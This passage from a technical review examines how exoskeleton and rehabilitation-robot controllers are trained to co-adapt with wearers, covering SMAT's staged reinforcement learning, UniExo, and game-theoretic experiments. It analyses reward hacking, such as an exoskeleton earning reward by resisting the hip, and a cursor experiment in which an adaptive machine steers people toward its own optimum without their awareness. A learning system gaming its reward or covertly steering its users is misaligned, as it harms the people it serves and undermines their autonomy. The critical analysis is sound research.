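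When the two policies learn together, they share one reward, which Yuan and colleagues call a team reward. It adds up terms for walking well, reducing muscle effort and delivering mechanical power. The simulated person is therefore rewarded whenever the exoskeleton delivers more power, whereas a real wearer benefits only if that power makes walking easier.

### Why two learners can upset each other

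Each learner estimates how good an action is from past experience with the other learner. By the time it acts on that estimate, the other learner's behavior has changed.

A small example shows how this can go wrong even when both want the same thing. Suppose a task needs an effort of 1, the person supplies $h$, the robot supplies $a$, and both try to make the error $e = 1 - h - a$ zero. At each update, a learner changes its contribution by $g\,e$. If only one of them learns, the next error is $(1-g)e$. If both learn at once, it is

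$$e_{next} = (1 - 2g)\,e$$

With $g = 1$, a single learner removes the error in one step. Two learners each add the whole missing effort, overshoot, and then both take it away again, so the error alternates between 1 and −1 forever. With $g = 1.2$, a single learner still settles, but the pair's error grows without limit. Smaller steps help, and with $g = 0.5$ the pair removes the error in one step.

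SMAT is trained with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far a policy moves in one update. Yuan and colleagues still warn of oscillating torque, badly timed help and training that breaks down.

Another difficulty is that an untrained robot pushes at random. A simulated person that has already learned to walk will walk worse when pushed this way, so the robot's quickest way to raise the shared reward is to stop pushing. In the SMAT experiments, this problem was better documented than the other.

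### Four stages

SMAT deals with both problems by introducing the changes one at a time.

1. **Walking.** The simulated person learns to walk at 1.25 metres per second without the exoskeleton. The reward favours the target speed, joint movements close to a recorded gait, low muscle activation and activation that changes smoothly.
2. **Carrying the device.** The exoskeleton goes on with its motors off. The reward stays the same, and the person adjusts to the extra mass.
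3. **Timing.** The researchers freeze the person's policy and train only the exoskeleton, with at most 6 newton-metres of torque. They add a reward for pushing in the direction the hip is moving and a penalty on hip muscle activation.
4. **Co-adaptation.** Both policies learn together. The torque limit rises to 25 newton-metres, the person's policy also receives the current exoskeleton torque as an input, and a new formula replaces the assistance reward from the timing stage.

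The weights changed considerably along the way:

| Reward term | Stages 1 and 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at the target speed | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Matching the recorded gait | 1.0 | 1.0, hips excluded | 1.0, hips excluded |
| Low activation of all muscles | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Smooth muscle activation | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Low activation of hip muscles | None | 2.0 | 5.0 |
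| Exoskeleton assistance | None | 4.0 | 4.0, new formula |
| Smooth exoskeleton torque | None | None | 1.0 |
| Low forces at the joint limits | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No excessive force under the feet | None | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If each training step is one control interval of 0.02 seconds, the first stage used about 74 days of simulated walking, the second used 37 days, the timing stage used six hours, and the last stage used 15 days. All of this would run in under a week on the researchers' eight-core computer.

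### How the rewards went wrong

The shared reward explains why the hips drop out of the gait-matching term after the second stage. That term rises whenever the hip follows the recorded path, regardless of what keeps it there. An exoskeleton could therefore hack the reward by resisting the hip and holding it to the path while the muscles worked against the motors. Neither SMAT paper includes a run with the hip term left on, so we don't know how often this would happen or how much extra reward it would bring.

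The next failure follows directly from the formula used in the timing stage. For each leg, the assistance reward is

$$r_3 = 0.5\,u^2\,\text{sign}(u\,\omega)$$

where $u$ is the torque as a fraction of the maximum and $\omega$ is the hip's angular velocity. The reward is positive if the motor pushes the way the hip is moving. Full torque earns four times as much as half torque, and the hip's speed doesn't matter, so this term favours a full push even when the hip is barely moving. A controller that stopped after this stage stayed at its torque limit for most of the stride and reversed abruptly as the toe left the ground. Yuan and colleagues note that such a jolt would be a safety concern on a real person.

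For the last stage they used

$$r_4 = 0.3\,u\,\hat\omega - 0.15\,u^2 - 2\max(0,\,|u| - 0.8)^2$$

Here $\hat\omega$ is the hip's velocity divided by 2 radians per second and capped at 1 in either direction. The first term rewards power, the second penalises large torques, and the third adds a penalty above 80% of the maximum. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best torque of $u = \hat\omega$ up to 0.8, and about 0.81 when the hip moves at 2 radians per second or faster. The trained controller peaked at 0.83. This close match suggests that the formula determined much of the torque pattern and left less for the simulated person's adaptation to influence.

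Without the timing stage, the exoskeleton hardly helped. Its torque peaked at 0.14, and it opposed the hip's movement for 32% of the stride, compared with 10% after the full training. This is because an untrained controller pushes at random, which earns less reward on average than doing nothing. If the hip moves at $\hat\omega = 0.5$ and the robot pushes with $u = 0.5$, a push in the right direction earns 0.0375 and a push in the wrong direction loses 0.1125. Guessing therefore loses 0.0375 on average, while doing nothing earns 0.

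Learning gets stuck at giving no help, even though well-timed help scores higher. The fully trained controller started the last stage with an assistance score of −0.12, worse than giving no help, because its torque was far too strong. But its timing was already roughly right, so weakening the torque raised the score to 0.08.

In another run, the researchers left out both the new assistance reward and the timing stage. The exoskeleton settled on a slight constant push backwards, which opposed the hip for 40% of the stride. This shows that the other terms don't produce useful help by themselves, but because both components were missing, we can't tell how much the new reward contributes.

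The more important missing test would use the last stage's reward while keeping the person's policy frozen. The controller that stopped after the timing stage was never trained with that reward, so its violent torque may have come from the earlier reward. The experiments therefore don't isolate the benefit of letting the simulated person adapt, which is the main idea behind the method.

The simulated benefits have a similar weakness. The first paper reports that activation of the right hip's muscles fell by 10.1% on average between the second and fourth stages, and the follow-up reports a 6.1% reduction for six muscle groups in both legs. But the simulated person's own reward also changed between those stages. The weight on low muscle activation rose fifteenfold and a large penalty on hip activation was added, so some of the reduction might have happened with the motors off. Training a second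 simulated person on the new reward without any torque would give a fair comparison.

### Eight adults on a treadmill

Breath measurements on real people avoid that problem, and they are also a good check because the reward did not include metabolic rate. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* reports tests on eight healthy adults aged 18 to 44, who walked at 1.25 metres per second with a 5.94 kg exoskeleton. The researchers used the same controller for all eight, without retraining or adjusting it for anyone. Its torque peaked at about 12 newton-metres, half the limit in the simulation.

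| Condition | Net metabolic rate | Hip range of motion |
|---|---|---|
| No exoskeleton | 3.11 W/kg | 44.0 degrees |
| Zero torque | 3.51 W/kg | 48.7 degrees |
| Assistance on | 2.83 W/kg | 62.0 degrees |

Assistance reduced net metabolic rate by 19.7% compared with zero torque and by 9.1% compared with no exoskeleton. Both figures are averages of each person's percentage change, and both reductions were statistically significant. The second reduction is smaller because wearing the unpowered device raised the walkers' energy use by 13.1%, so the motors first had to offset the effort of carrying the added weight.

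The researchers measured walking without the device and with zero torque both before and after the assisted trials, then averaged the two readings to cancel any steady drift, such as gradual tiredness. All eight people used less energy with assistance than without the exoskeleton, by about 2% to 19%. Three people saved less than 5%, while repeated measurements of ordinary walking differed by 6.9% on average. The group result is convincing, but those three people's savings could be measurement noise.

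Each person had 15 minutes to get used to the device before the measurements, five with the motors off and ten with assistance. A hip device may be quicker to learn than the Stanford ankle exoskeleton, which took people about 109 minutes, but these eight people were probably still beginners. With practice, the device may save them more energy, and they may draw less power from the motors.

The test also doesn't show the wearer and the exoskeleton adapting to each other. The exoskeleton's policy stopped learning before anyone put it on. Its torque still followed the wearer's hips, but only the wearer could keep learning, and a single session shows people at just one point in that learning.

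### Does the reward favour bigger leg swings?

The most striking change in the walkers was a 41% rise in hip range, which came mainly from lifting the thigh further forward. The researchers describe the rise as evidence of altered coordination, consistent with co-adaptation. Step rate and stride length hardly changed, so the walkers presumably lifted their knees higher without stepping further. The sensors were only on the pelvis and thighs, so the data don't cover the knees and ankles.

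A less flattering explanation is that $r_4$ rewards a faster hip. At the best torque for a given hip speed, $r_4$ equals $0.15\,\hat\omega^2$ until the limits on torque and speed take effect, so it rises with the square of the hip's speed. At the same step rate, a wider swing means a faster hip. If the hip moves like a pendulum at 110 steps a minute, widening its range from 44 to 62 degrees raises the best available $r_4$ by about a quarter. Without those limits, it would nearly double.

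During the last stage, both policies could collect that extra reward. The simulated person could swing its legs further, giving the exoskeleton a faster hip to push. The term for matching the hip to the recorded gait would have discouraged this, but the researchers had turned it off to prevent the other exploit. The penalties on muscle activity and the terms for matching the knees, ankles and pelvis still discouraged an exaggerated gait, so a wider swing wouldn't necessarily have increased the total reward.

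Real walkers don't receive this reward, and their larger leg swing has a simpler mechanical explanation. A motor that pushes roughly in proportion to hip speed adds to whatever movement is already under way, so the leg swings further even if the wearer learns nothing.

The evidence from other controllers is mixed. The controller in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* widened its wearers' leg swings almost as much, without a power reward in its final training. The effect therefore probably doesn't require such a reward, although the versions with and without it were not independent. The SMAT follow-up doesn't settle whether its own reward encouraged the larger swings. Retraining the controller without the power term and testing both versions on the same people would check this directly.

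It might also help to give the simulated person and the exoskeleton separate rewards, with the hip-matching term only in the person's. The person would then be rewarded for keeping a normal gait, but the exoskeleton would not be rewarded for using its motors to hold the hip in place.

It isn't clear that the larger swing is bad. The walkers saved energy, and some might not mind lifting their knees. But someone with a painful hip might mind, and neither the power term nor the breath measurement would reveal the pain.

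### Training everything at once

Two years earlier, Luo, Jiang and colleagues had trained a simulated person and a hip exoskeleton's controller at the same time in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (2024). Their model had 208 muscles and three neural networks. The first network learned to imitate walking, running and stair climbing from ten seconds of recorded movement for each. The second found muscle activations that produced the movement with little effort, and the third controlled the exoskeleton. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card.

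Eight people then tested the exoskeleton in each activity. They used 24.3% less energy walking, 13.1% less running and 15.4% less climbing stairs than they did without it. Simultaneous training can therefore produce a useful controller despite the risk of instability.

The 24.3% is much better than SMAT's 9.1%, but the comparison is weak evidence about the training methods because the hardware also matters. Luo's exoskeleton weighed 3.2 kg, could supply up to 18 newton-metres, and raised energy use by only 5.4% when worn unpowered. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to compare staged and simultaneous training across different reward designs. The staged approach is now more common, though. Liu and colleagues' survey lists five representative systems that learn exoskeleton assistance in simulation, and four of them use stages.

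The two teams also treated gait matching in opposite ways. Luo and colleagues included it in the exoskeleton's reward as a safeguard, so that the exoskeleton could score highly only if the simulated person followed the recorded movement. The SMAT researchers thought it could let the motors earn reward by resisting the hip. Both could be right, because Luo's reward also contained terms for muscle work and the exoskeleton's energy use, which would reduce the total reward for holding the hip in place.

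However, keeping the recorded gait limits what the simulated person can learn. Luo's model could change which muscles it used, but its reward favored the same joint movements whether or not the exoskeleton was helping. The real walkers in the SMAT test changed their hip range by 18 degrees. Luo's controller would have coped with some change in hip range, but it switches assistance off if the wearer's range differs from the recorded one by more than 50%.

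### UniExo and the muscles that cancel out

A later system from the SMAT group tries to detect one kind of compensation through the reward. In *UniExo*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) first trained an 80-muscle model to walk, turn, run and walk backwards, using a total of about 81 minutes of recorded movement. They then trained an exoskeleton network to predict the turning force at the model's hips, and used that network as the starting point for training the two together. Like SMAT's timing stage, this gives the robot reasonable timing for its pushes before the combined training begins.

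The main term in the exoskeleton's reward is

$$3\,e^{-0.025\,|\tau_{muscle}|}, \qquad \tau_{muscle} = \tau_{net} - \tau_{exo}$$

where $\tau_{net}$ is the total torque at the hip and $\tau_{exo}$ is the exoskeleton's share. If a movement needs 40 newton-metres and the exoskeleton supplies 12, the muscles must supply the remaining 28, and the term is worth 1.49. With no help it would be worth 1.10.

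This term can miss wasted effort. The muscles that bend the hip might supply 28 newton-metres while the opposing muscles rest, or 48 while the opposing muscles pull back with 20, and the net torque is 28 either way. Pulling in both directions at once is called co-contraction, and people often do it when a device feels unpredictable. UniExo therefore has another term, $e^{-4\bar a}$, where $\bar a$ is the average activation of 22 hip muscles. If co-contraction doubles that average from 0.1 to 0.2, the term falls from 0.67 to 0.45.

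The fix covers only those 22 muscles. The researchers acknowledge that lower hip activation may come with more load on other muscles. A general effort penalty includes all 80 muscles, but its weight is 0.05, one-twentieth of the weight on the hip muscles, so a knee muscle could do a lot of extra work before that penalty outweighed a gain at the hip.

UniExo also kept hip matching in the shared reward, along with a reward for power. In simulation, joint training raised the share of the exoskeleton's work that helped the movement from 82.9% to 94.4% for walking and from 57.1% to 82.3% for walking backwards. If the reward had come mainly from the motors resisting the hip, those figures should have been much lower. So the exploit SMAT guards against isn't inevitable.

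Six people then used the device on a treadmill at four speeds, and their hip range rose by only 3 to 5 degrees. The matching term may have restrained the leg swings in training, as it could have done in SMAT, but this is only a guess because the two systems differ in many other ways, including the device's weight and the controller's starting point. The researchers didn't measure metabolic rate, so the test shows that the motors pushed at suitable times but not whether the walkers benefited.

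### What the simulated person leaves out

In all these systems, the simulated person adapts only by maximising a reward or minimising a loss that the designers wrote. SMAT trains its simulated person to keep its speed, resemble a recording, use its muscles sparingly and avoid large forces. During joint training, the objective also favours power delivered by the motors.

The score accounts for comfort only indirectly, through penalties on sudden torque and large joint forces, so a strap that rubs has no effect on it. The simulation also leaves out fear. After an unexpected push, a real beginner may stiffen her legs or take shorter steps for the next few minutes in case it happens again. The simulated person has no memory of earlier pushes except what training has built into its policy, and from the fourth stage it receives the exact torque as an input.

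The simulated person also can't get tired in a way that affects its decisions, because the policy's inputs don't include how long it has been walking or how fatigued its muscles are. After an hour, it would respond to the same body position just as it did in the first minute. McDonald and colleagues suggest that muscle fatigue may be a key influence on gait in real walkers.

The simulated person probably resembles a real one least in how it learns. Selinger's walkers kept their original gait until someone made them explore, but a simulated person constantly tries random variations because its training algorithm adds them. It then practises with the moving exoskeleton for about 15 simulated days, whereas the real wearers had ten minutes before testing. The controller may therefore be suited to a kind of expertise that real wearers have not yet developed and may never develop.

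The follow-up SMAT paper describes the staged training as consistent with how people adapt, since a wearer first finds a stable gait and then learns to use the help. In the first paper, Yuan and colleagues more cautiously call the stages "inspired by, not a validated model of, human motor adaptation". That seems the better description, because people don't usually spend weeks carrying a switched-off exoskeleton before anyone turns it on.

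The models also don't always match measurements. When the simulated person first put on the unpowered SMAT device, several of its hip muscles became less active, while real wearers used 13.1% more energy. Both results could be true, because other muscles in the model worked harder. But the simulated person had also had 50% more practice by then, so learning may explain why its hip muscles became less active. In UniExo's model, a large muscle at the front of the thigh is most active while the leg swings forward, whereas in recordings from real people it peaks just after the foot lands. A controller that learned to reduce that muscle's effort in the model could easily help a real person at the wrong time.

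Even so, the controllers reduce energy use in real people. The simulation may capture enough of how people adapt, or the adaptation may hardly matter. Healthy walkers have broadly similar gaits, and a controller that pushes smoothly in the direction of hip movement may help most of them, however it was designed. Luo and colleagues also varied the simulated muscles' strength and the exoskeleton's properties during training, which should make a controller less dependent on any one model of a person.

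Simpler controllers support the second possibility. Yuan and colleagues compare SMAT with an earlier hip controller that bases its torque on delayed measurements of the wearer's movement and needs no simulated muscles. At a similar average torque, SMAT delivered 13.6 watts of helpful power and the earlier controller delivered 9.9 to 11.6, but the tests used different people and slightly different speeds.

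Most of the evidence for joint training also comes from closely connected researchers. Xianlian Zhou co-wrote both SMAT papers, UniExo and the 2024 paper, and Luo and one teammate are inventors on intellectual property related to their controller. The SMAT follow-up does cite a different group, Barati and colleagues, whose simulation-trained controller reduced the energy used in walking by 15.2% compared with no exoskeleton. Their simulated person used a reflex-based model.

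For therapy, the problem goes beyond realism, because the reward in SMAT's last stage gives the most weight to low hip muscle activation. The simulated person therefore learns to let the motors take over where it can, which would be slacking in a stroke patient. Luo and colleagues suggest that their method could simulate people with stroke or cerebral palsy if designers rewrote the reward. Designers would also have to let the simulated patient recover through effort and lose ability through lack of it. Muscles in the current models don't grow stronger with use, so an exoskeleton that did all the work would do the simulated patient no long-term harm.

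Researchers could test fairly directly, on healthy walkers, whether simulating adaptation helps. They could train two controllers with the same reward, one with a simulated person that keeps learning and one with a frozen copy, and have the same people use both for several days. If the first controller did no better than the second as the wearers gained experience, simulating adaptation would have added no benefit over a fixed model.

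## What if the robot predicts and steers how the person will respond?

A simulated wearer may not adapt as a real one does, so the robot could instead work out the real person's response while the two are in contact. Researchers who try this usually use game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's result depends on both players' choices. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) applies it to two partners who push on the same object or limb. Each partner has a cost function, and the movement depends on both partners' forces.

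### A small game, solved

Take again the task that needs an effort of 1, with $h$ from the person and $a$ from the robot, and call the shortfall $e = 1 - h - a$. This time each side has a cost, which rises with the shortfall and with its own effort:

$$J_{person} = e^2 + h^2, \qquad J_{robot} = e^2 + a^2$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If the robot's help stays fixed, the person's cost is lowest when $h = e$. Likewise, the robot's cost is lowest when $a = e$. Both conditions hold at the equilibrium, and $h$, $a$ and $e$ add up to 1, so each is one third.

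In a Stackelberg outcome, one player leads by choosing first, knowing how the other will respond. The person's best response to any amount of help is $h = (1-a)/2$, which leaves a shortfall of the same size. If the robot leads, its cost is therefore $(1-a)^2/4 + a^2$, which is lowest at $a = 0.2$, where the person supplies 0.4.

| Outcome | Robot's help | Person's effort | Shortfall | Person's cost |
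|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Robot leads | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Robot leads, with a penalty on the person's effort | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the robot holds back because it can count on the person to make up part of the difference.

The last row adds $3h^2$ to the robot's cost function, as a designer might to reward low muscle activity. The leading robot now gives more help, because help makes the person relax. This penalty would change nothing at the Nash equilibrium, where the robot takes the person's effort as given and ignores its own influence on it. Anticipation lets the robot increase its reward through the adaptation term, the part that comes from changing the person. In this game, an anticipating robot helps less than the Nash robot when the weight on the person's effort is below 1, and more when it is above 1.

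The person's own cost is lowest in the last row. That cost covers only momentary effort and error, so we can't use it to judge whether a stroke patient is better off.

### Three experiments with a cursor

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested online whether real people respond as these calculations predict, using three groups of 20 people. Each person moved a cursor from side to side with a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height showed the person's cost, which depended on the cursor position $h$ and on a number $m$ chosen by the machine. The machine had a different cost, and the participants couldn't see its choices. A session lasted 10 to 14 minutes and paid $2.

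The researchers chose the two cost functions so that each kind of equilibrium fell in a different place. They gave the machine a different way of learning in each experiment.

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted $m$ during each 40-second trial to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, the researchers fixed $m$ at its Nash value, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. This result is less impressive than it may seem, because people only had to find the shortest bar. At the fastest speed, $m$ copied $h$, and people settled near the Stackelberg outcome in which the person leads.

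In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it. It shifted its rule by a constant between two 20-second trials, measured how far the person's choice moved, and adopted the best rule for a person who responds that way. After ten rounds, behaviour had moved towards an equilibrium where each side's expectation of the other is correct. This change was statistically significant for the rules the players followed but not for their actions.

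In the third experiment, the machine used the rule $m = Lh$ and adjusted $L$ without estimating the person's strategy. It tried two slightly different values of $L$ in successive trials, then moved $L$ in whichever direction lowered its own cost. Over ten rounds, people's choices moved towards the machine's optimum, the point it would have picked if it had controlled both players.

The formulas show how this works. When $m = Lh$, the only part of the person's cost that favours one side of the screen over the other is

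$$\left(\frac{2}{15} - \frac{22}{75}L\right)h$$

With $L = 1$, the bar is shortest at $h = 0.2$. With $L = 5/11$, this term disappears and the bar is shortest at $h = 0$, where the machine's cost is zero. The person is still following the instructions perfectly, but the machine has changed which choice is best for her.

The costs below follow from the published formulas at the exact equilibria. They are not measured averages.

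| Machine's way of learning | Outcome people moved towards | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (slowest speed) | Nash | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person at once | Stackelberg, person leads | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates the person's response | Mutually correct expectations | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its rule by its own cost | Machine's optimum | 0.096 | 0 |

The machine that modelled the person did worst on its own objective, while the one that did not model how people think achieved its objective. So a robot can steer its user without a theory of how she thinks, as long as it has a rule for reacting to her and enough trials to find which version of the rule scores better. Ten rounds of two 20-second trials took less than seven minutes.

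Steering also left people better off than one might expect. By these formulas, the person's loss at the machine's optimum is a fifth higher than if the person led, but a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

The third result leaves some questions open. The final values of $L$ still differed significantly from 5/11, although the machine's cost no longer differed significantly from its minimum. Boredom might also explain the result, since the machine's optimum was at the centre of the screen, where a bored participant might leave the cursor. That is less likely because each trial began with an instruction to move the cursor to a random position, and Chasnov and colleagues also ran versions with the optimum elsewhere.

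### From a cursor to a leg

The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that a machine's learning rule can determine where people end up if they can see their cost and change it within seconds. A person in an exoskeleton has no bar showing her cost, so she has to sense her own effort and may need prompting to explore, as Selinger's walkers did. How the cost is displayed may matter even for a cursor. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) compares people who see only their current cost with people who see a small map of the costs nearby.

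A cursor also has no weight, and moving it doesn't tire anyone or hurt. Most importantly, the researchers chose what the participants had to minimize. What a walker minimizes is unknown. It is probably a mix of energy, muscle effort and discomfort, and it may change as she learns. A machine might steer a wearer's step length within minutes and still have no predictable effect on how she walks after a month.

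Some evidence from real movement agrees with the cursor game. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into tasks in which two people competed for control while trying to save effort. Pairs mostly ended at Nash equilibria. When one person played both sides, one with each hand, the result was cooperative, so the task's mechanics alone can't explain the Nash outcomes.

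Reflex-like responses also seem to take a partner into account. In Sullivan and colleagues' joint-reaching experiment (*Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*), a person's rapid, involuntary correction to a sudden visual disturbance depended on how accurate the partner had to be, as a game-theoretic model predicted. People may therefore adapt to a robot's aims without deciding to, in which case asking them about it would be less informative.

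These were pairs of humans, though. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) studies interfaces that are closer to an assistive device. They turn a user's biological signals into commands while the software and the user both adapt. Burden co-chaired her committee.

### Slacking as the best response

Parodi, Viola and colleagues (2024), in *Rehabilitation as a game*, apply the Nash equilibrium to stroke therapy. They argue that a patient who slacks is responding optimally to a partner who will finish the movement anyway, rather than failing to follow the treatment. To get more effort from the patient, the robot has to have a different cost function.

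Their robot's cost penalises missing the target, still moving at the end of the reach, and using force:

$$J_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega_p|x_T - x(T)|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega_v|\dot x(T)|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}r_R\sum|u_R(t)|^2$$

Here $x(T)$ is the hand's final position, $x_T$ is the target, $\dot x(T)$ is the final speed, and $u_R$ is the robot's force. The weights $\omega_p$ and $\omega_v$ set how much errors in final position and speed matter. The weight $r_R$ makes the robot "lazy" when it is high and "generous" when it is low. Parodi and colleagues assume the patient has a cost of the same form.

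They say that the robot must be lazier than the patient, and the small game above shows why. Give the person's effort a weight $r_h$ and the robot's a weight $r_a$. At the Nash equilibrium, $h = e/r_h$ and $a = e/r_a$, so

$$\frac{h}{a} = \frac{r_a}{r_h}$$

The person does more than the robot only if the robot's effort has the larger weight. With $r_h = 1$, a robot with a weight of 0.1 supplies 0.83 of the effort and the person supplies 0.08. With a weight of 10, the robot supplies 0.05 and the person 0.48, almost the 0.50 she would supply alone. This rule resembles the one Emken and colleagues derived, in which the robot has to reduce its effort faster than the person does, but it compares the weights on effort rather than the rates at which effort declines.

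The robot sets its assistance by estimating the patient's force from the hand's movement and a model of how the two bodies move together. It uses the estimate in the next reach, and repeating this should bring the pair to the equilibrium. In therapy, the plan is for the robot to help a lot at first and less as the patient improves.

The evidence so far is a demonstration with a healthy person, who made 10 cm reaches to six targets in experiments of 60 trials. As expected from the weights, the generous robot ($r_R = 0.1$) pushed harder and the reaches were nearly straight, while the lazy one ($r_R = 10$) pushed less and the reaches were more curved. The experiment compared two fixed settings, so it didn't test the gradual withdrawal, and the paper doesn't report whether the person worked harder with the lazy robot.

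A Nash robot of this kind gives the best response to the patient's present behaviour and is not designed to change her. The steering comes from raising $r_R$ from week to week, which a therapist or a schedule would have to do in the current version.

### Estimating a person's strategy from a handle

Parodi's robot builds on a controller from *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019). In a differential game, the players act continuously and their costs add up over the movement. Here the person holds a handle on the end of a robot arm and reaches for a target while the robot's motors push on the same handle.

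Li explains the method in ASME's *Game Theory Helps Robot Design*. The robot compares how far the handle moved with how far its own motors should have moved it, and attributes the difference to the person. If the motors alone would have moved the handle 4 cm and it moved 6, the person accounts for the other 2. The robot uses many such differences to estimate the person's strategy, meaning how much force she applies for a given error, and then computes its own best response.

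*Ask this robot for a helping hand* (Drnach and Ting, 2019), a commentary published alongside the paper, describes the tests. In simulation, the robot kept up with a person whose strength slowly returned and with one whose progress was erratic. In tests with healthy people, it gave more help to those too weak to complete the reach. As they improved, it switched without reprogramming from helping to competing, for example by moving the handle away from the target.

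The best argument for anticipation is that a robot can leave a person an error she is able to correct if it can predict how much force she will apply in response. A robot that only reacts to errors helps whenever she struggles, whatever the reason. Drnach and Ting add that giving slightly too little help can keep people from slacking. Tests with healthy people can't show whether patients recover better this way.

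### A better score and a smaller share

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams*, Flipse (2021) extended Li's approach to a steering wheel that a person and a robot turned together. The 18 participants tried to follow a moving reference. Under one strategy, the robot did less when the person did more, as in assist-as-needed control. Under the other, it mirrored the person, doing more when she did more.

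Assist-as-needed and mirroring both improved tracking compared with steering alone, and assist-as-needed improved it most. But assist-as-needed also gave people a smaller share of the control, both by the robot's estimate and by their own. An optimiser rewarded for reducing tracking error would choose assist-as-needed. Flipse recommends mirroring because it improved performance and kept people involved.

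A newer experiment changed the person's share with a single setting. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, tested a wrist exoskeleton on 30 healthy adults who followed a moving target while carrying a 1 kg load. Etienne Burdet, who also worked on the 2012 framework and Li's controller, is one of the authors. The robot repeatedly estimates the person's cost from the last quarter of a second and plans 1.5 seconds ahead. Its own cost is

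$$J_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\int\left[\text{error} + (1.5 - \lambda)\,u_r^2 + (0.5 + \lambda)\,u_h^2\right]dt$$

where $u_r$ and $u_h$ are the robot's and the person's torques. At $\lambda = 0$, the person's effort counts a third as much as the robot's, and at $\lambda = 1$ it counts three times as much. The robot plays a Nash equilibrium, but the penalty on the person's effort still matters, unlike in the one-shot game, because a push now reduces the error she will respond to a moment later.

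Twenty of the participants tried four values of $\lambda$ in two-minute trials. With each increase, they applied less torque and the robot applied more. The muscle that lifts the wrist also became less active, with no sign that people were tensing opposing muscles instead. Position error was again a poor guide to how much torque the person and the robot each applied. It didn't differ significantly between any two settings, although that comparison had less statistical power than the others.

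Hafs and colleagues point out that people didn't rely on the robot as much as they could have. At $\lambda = 1$, however, individual differences in effort no longer matched those at the other settings, and the researchers say that people became more passive. They propose using $\lambda$ to teach people by starting with full assistance and gradually lowering it. But if an outer program tuned $\lambda$ to reduce muscle activity, it could hinder learning instead. The robot plans only 1.5 seconds ahead, so its planning can't account for the benefit of a skill that takes weeks to develop. Any teaching therefore depends on the goal of whoever chooses $\lambda$.

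### When the robot is wrong about the person

In the small game, the leading robot gives 0.2 because its model assumes the person's effort has a weight of 1. If the patient is weak and the true weight is 3, she supplies 0.2 instead of the expected 0.4, leaving a shortfall of 0.6. A robot with the right model would have given 0.36. If the robot instead assumes a weight of 3 when the true weight is 1, it gives too much help, 0.36 rather than 0.2, and the person's effort drops from 0.40 to 0.32.

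A robot that keeps measuring can correct this kind of mistake, since the shortfall divided by the person's effort gives the weight. But it can learn only the ratio of the weights on effort and error. A patient with the cost $e^2 + 3h^2$ finds effort hard, and one with the cost $\tfrac{1}{3}e^2 + h^2$ cares little about hitting the target. They behave identically, because multiplying a cost by a constant doesn't change which choice is best. Yet the first may need more help and the second a more interesting exercise. Hafs and colleagues fix the weight on the person's effort at 1 and estimate the weight on error, which is sensible but can't distinguish these two patients.

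The researchers treat the estimated weight on position error as a measure of how involved the person is, and it falls within seconds when people follow an instruction to relax. But it also fell as the robot's setting $\lambda$ rose. If the model were right and people had fixed costs, changing $\lambda$ would change their torque but not that weight. Either the robot's behaviour changed how much people cared about accuracy, or the model counts an effect of the interaction as part of the person's costs. The shifting weight shows only that people respond to the robot, not that they solve the game, although the researchers see compelling evidence that people behave in a game-like manner.

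The model also tended to underestimate people's torque, which accounted for most of its average error of about 0.3 newton-metres. In therapy, a robot with that bias might give too much help. According to Hafs and colleagues, earlier controllers, including Li's, cannot identify a person's cost function if the person performs the task without error. Planning over a limited period avoids this problem. None of these methods has been tested on patients with spasticity, whose muscles may resist in ways that have little to do with what they are trying to minimise.

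The third cursor machine can't make these mistakes because it has no model of the person's cost. But that doesn't make it safer, because the user is protected only by what the designer writes into the machine's own cost. Chasnov and colleagues note that designers of assistive devices choose this cost with the user's energy use or preferences in mind. If they choose poorly, the machine steers the user further in the wrong direction as it learns more accurately.

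### Consent and limits

Chasnov and colleagues conclude that where a machine's goals conflict with people's, it may be necessary to limit the algorithms to protect safety, autonomy and well-being, but they don't specify the limits. Hafs and colleagues cap the robot's torque at 2 newton-metres, for safety and because of the hardware. This doesn't stop the robot from influencing people, since all the changes in effort they measured happened below that cap.

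Their participants gave written consent to take part in an experiment, which is different from a patient agreeing that a robot may change how hard she works. None of these researchers appears to propose a procedure for getting that agreement. A procedure that relied on the patient noticing the robot's influence would be hard to write, because the cursor players couldn't see the machine's choices and involuntary corrections happen before anyone can object to them.

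A workable version might have the patient and therapist agree on what $\lambda$ is for, who may change it and how fast. The robot could estimate the patient's strategy but could not tune $\lambda$ to improve its own score. This would rule out the method of the third cursor experiment, in which the machine adjusted its rule by trial and error, but would still allow moment-to-moment adjustment like Li's. It would also give up some benefit, because a robot might find a better schedule for withdrawing help than a therapist with twenty other patients.

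## How can a reward be tested for compensation and dependence?

A therapist who decides how quickly a robot withdraws its help needs to know whether the patient is recovering or just leaning on the machine. The robot's score can't tell her, because it may rise in both cases. A designer or reviewer can find out more with a series of fairly ordinary measurements:

1. State what the assistance is for.
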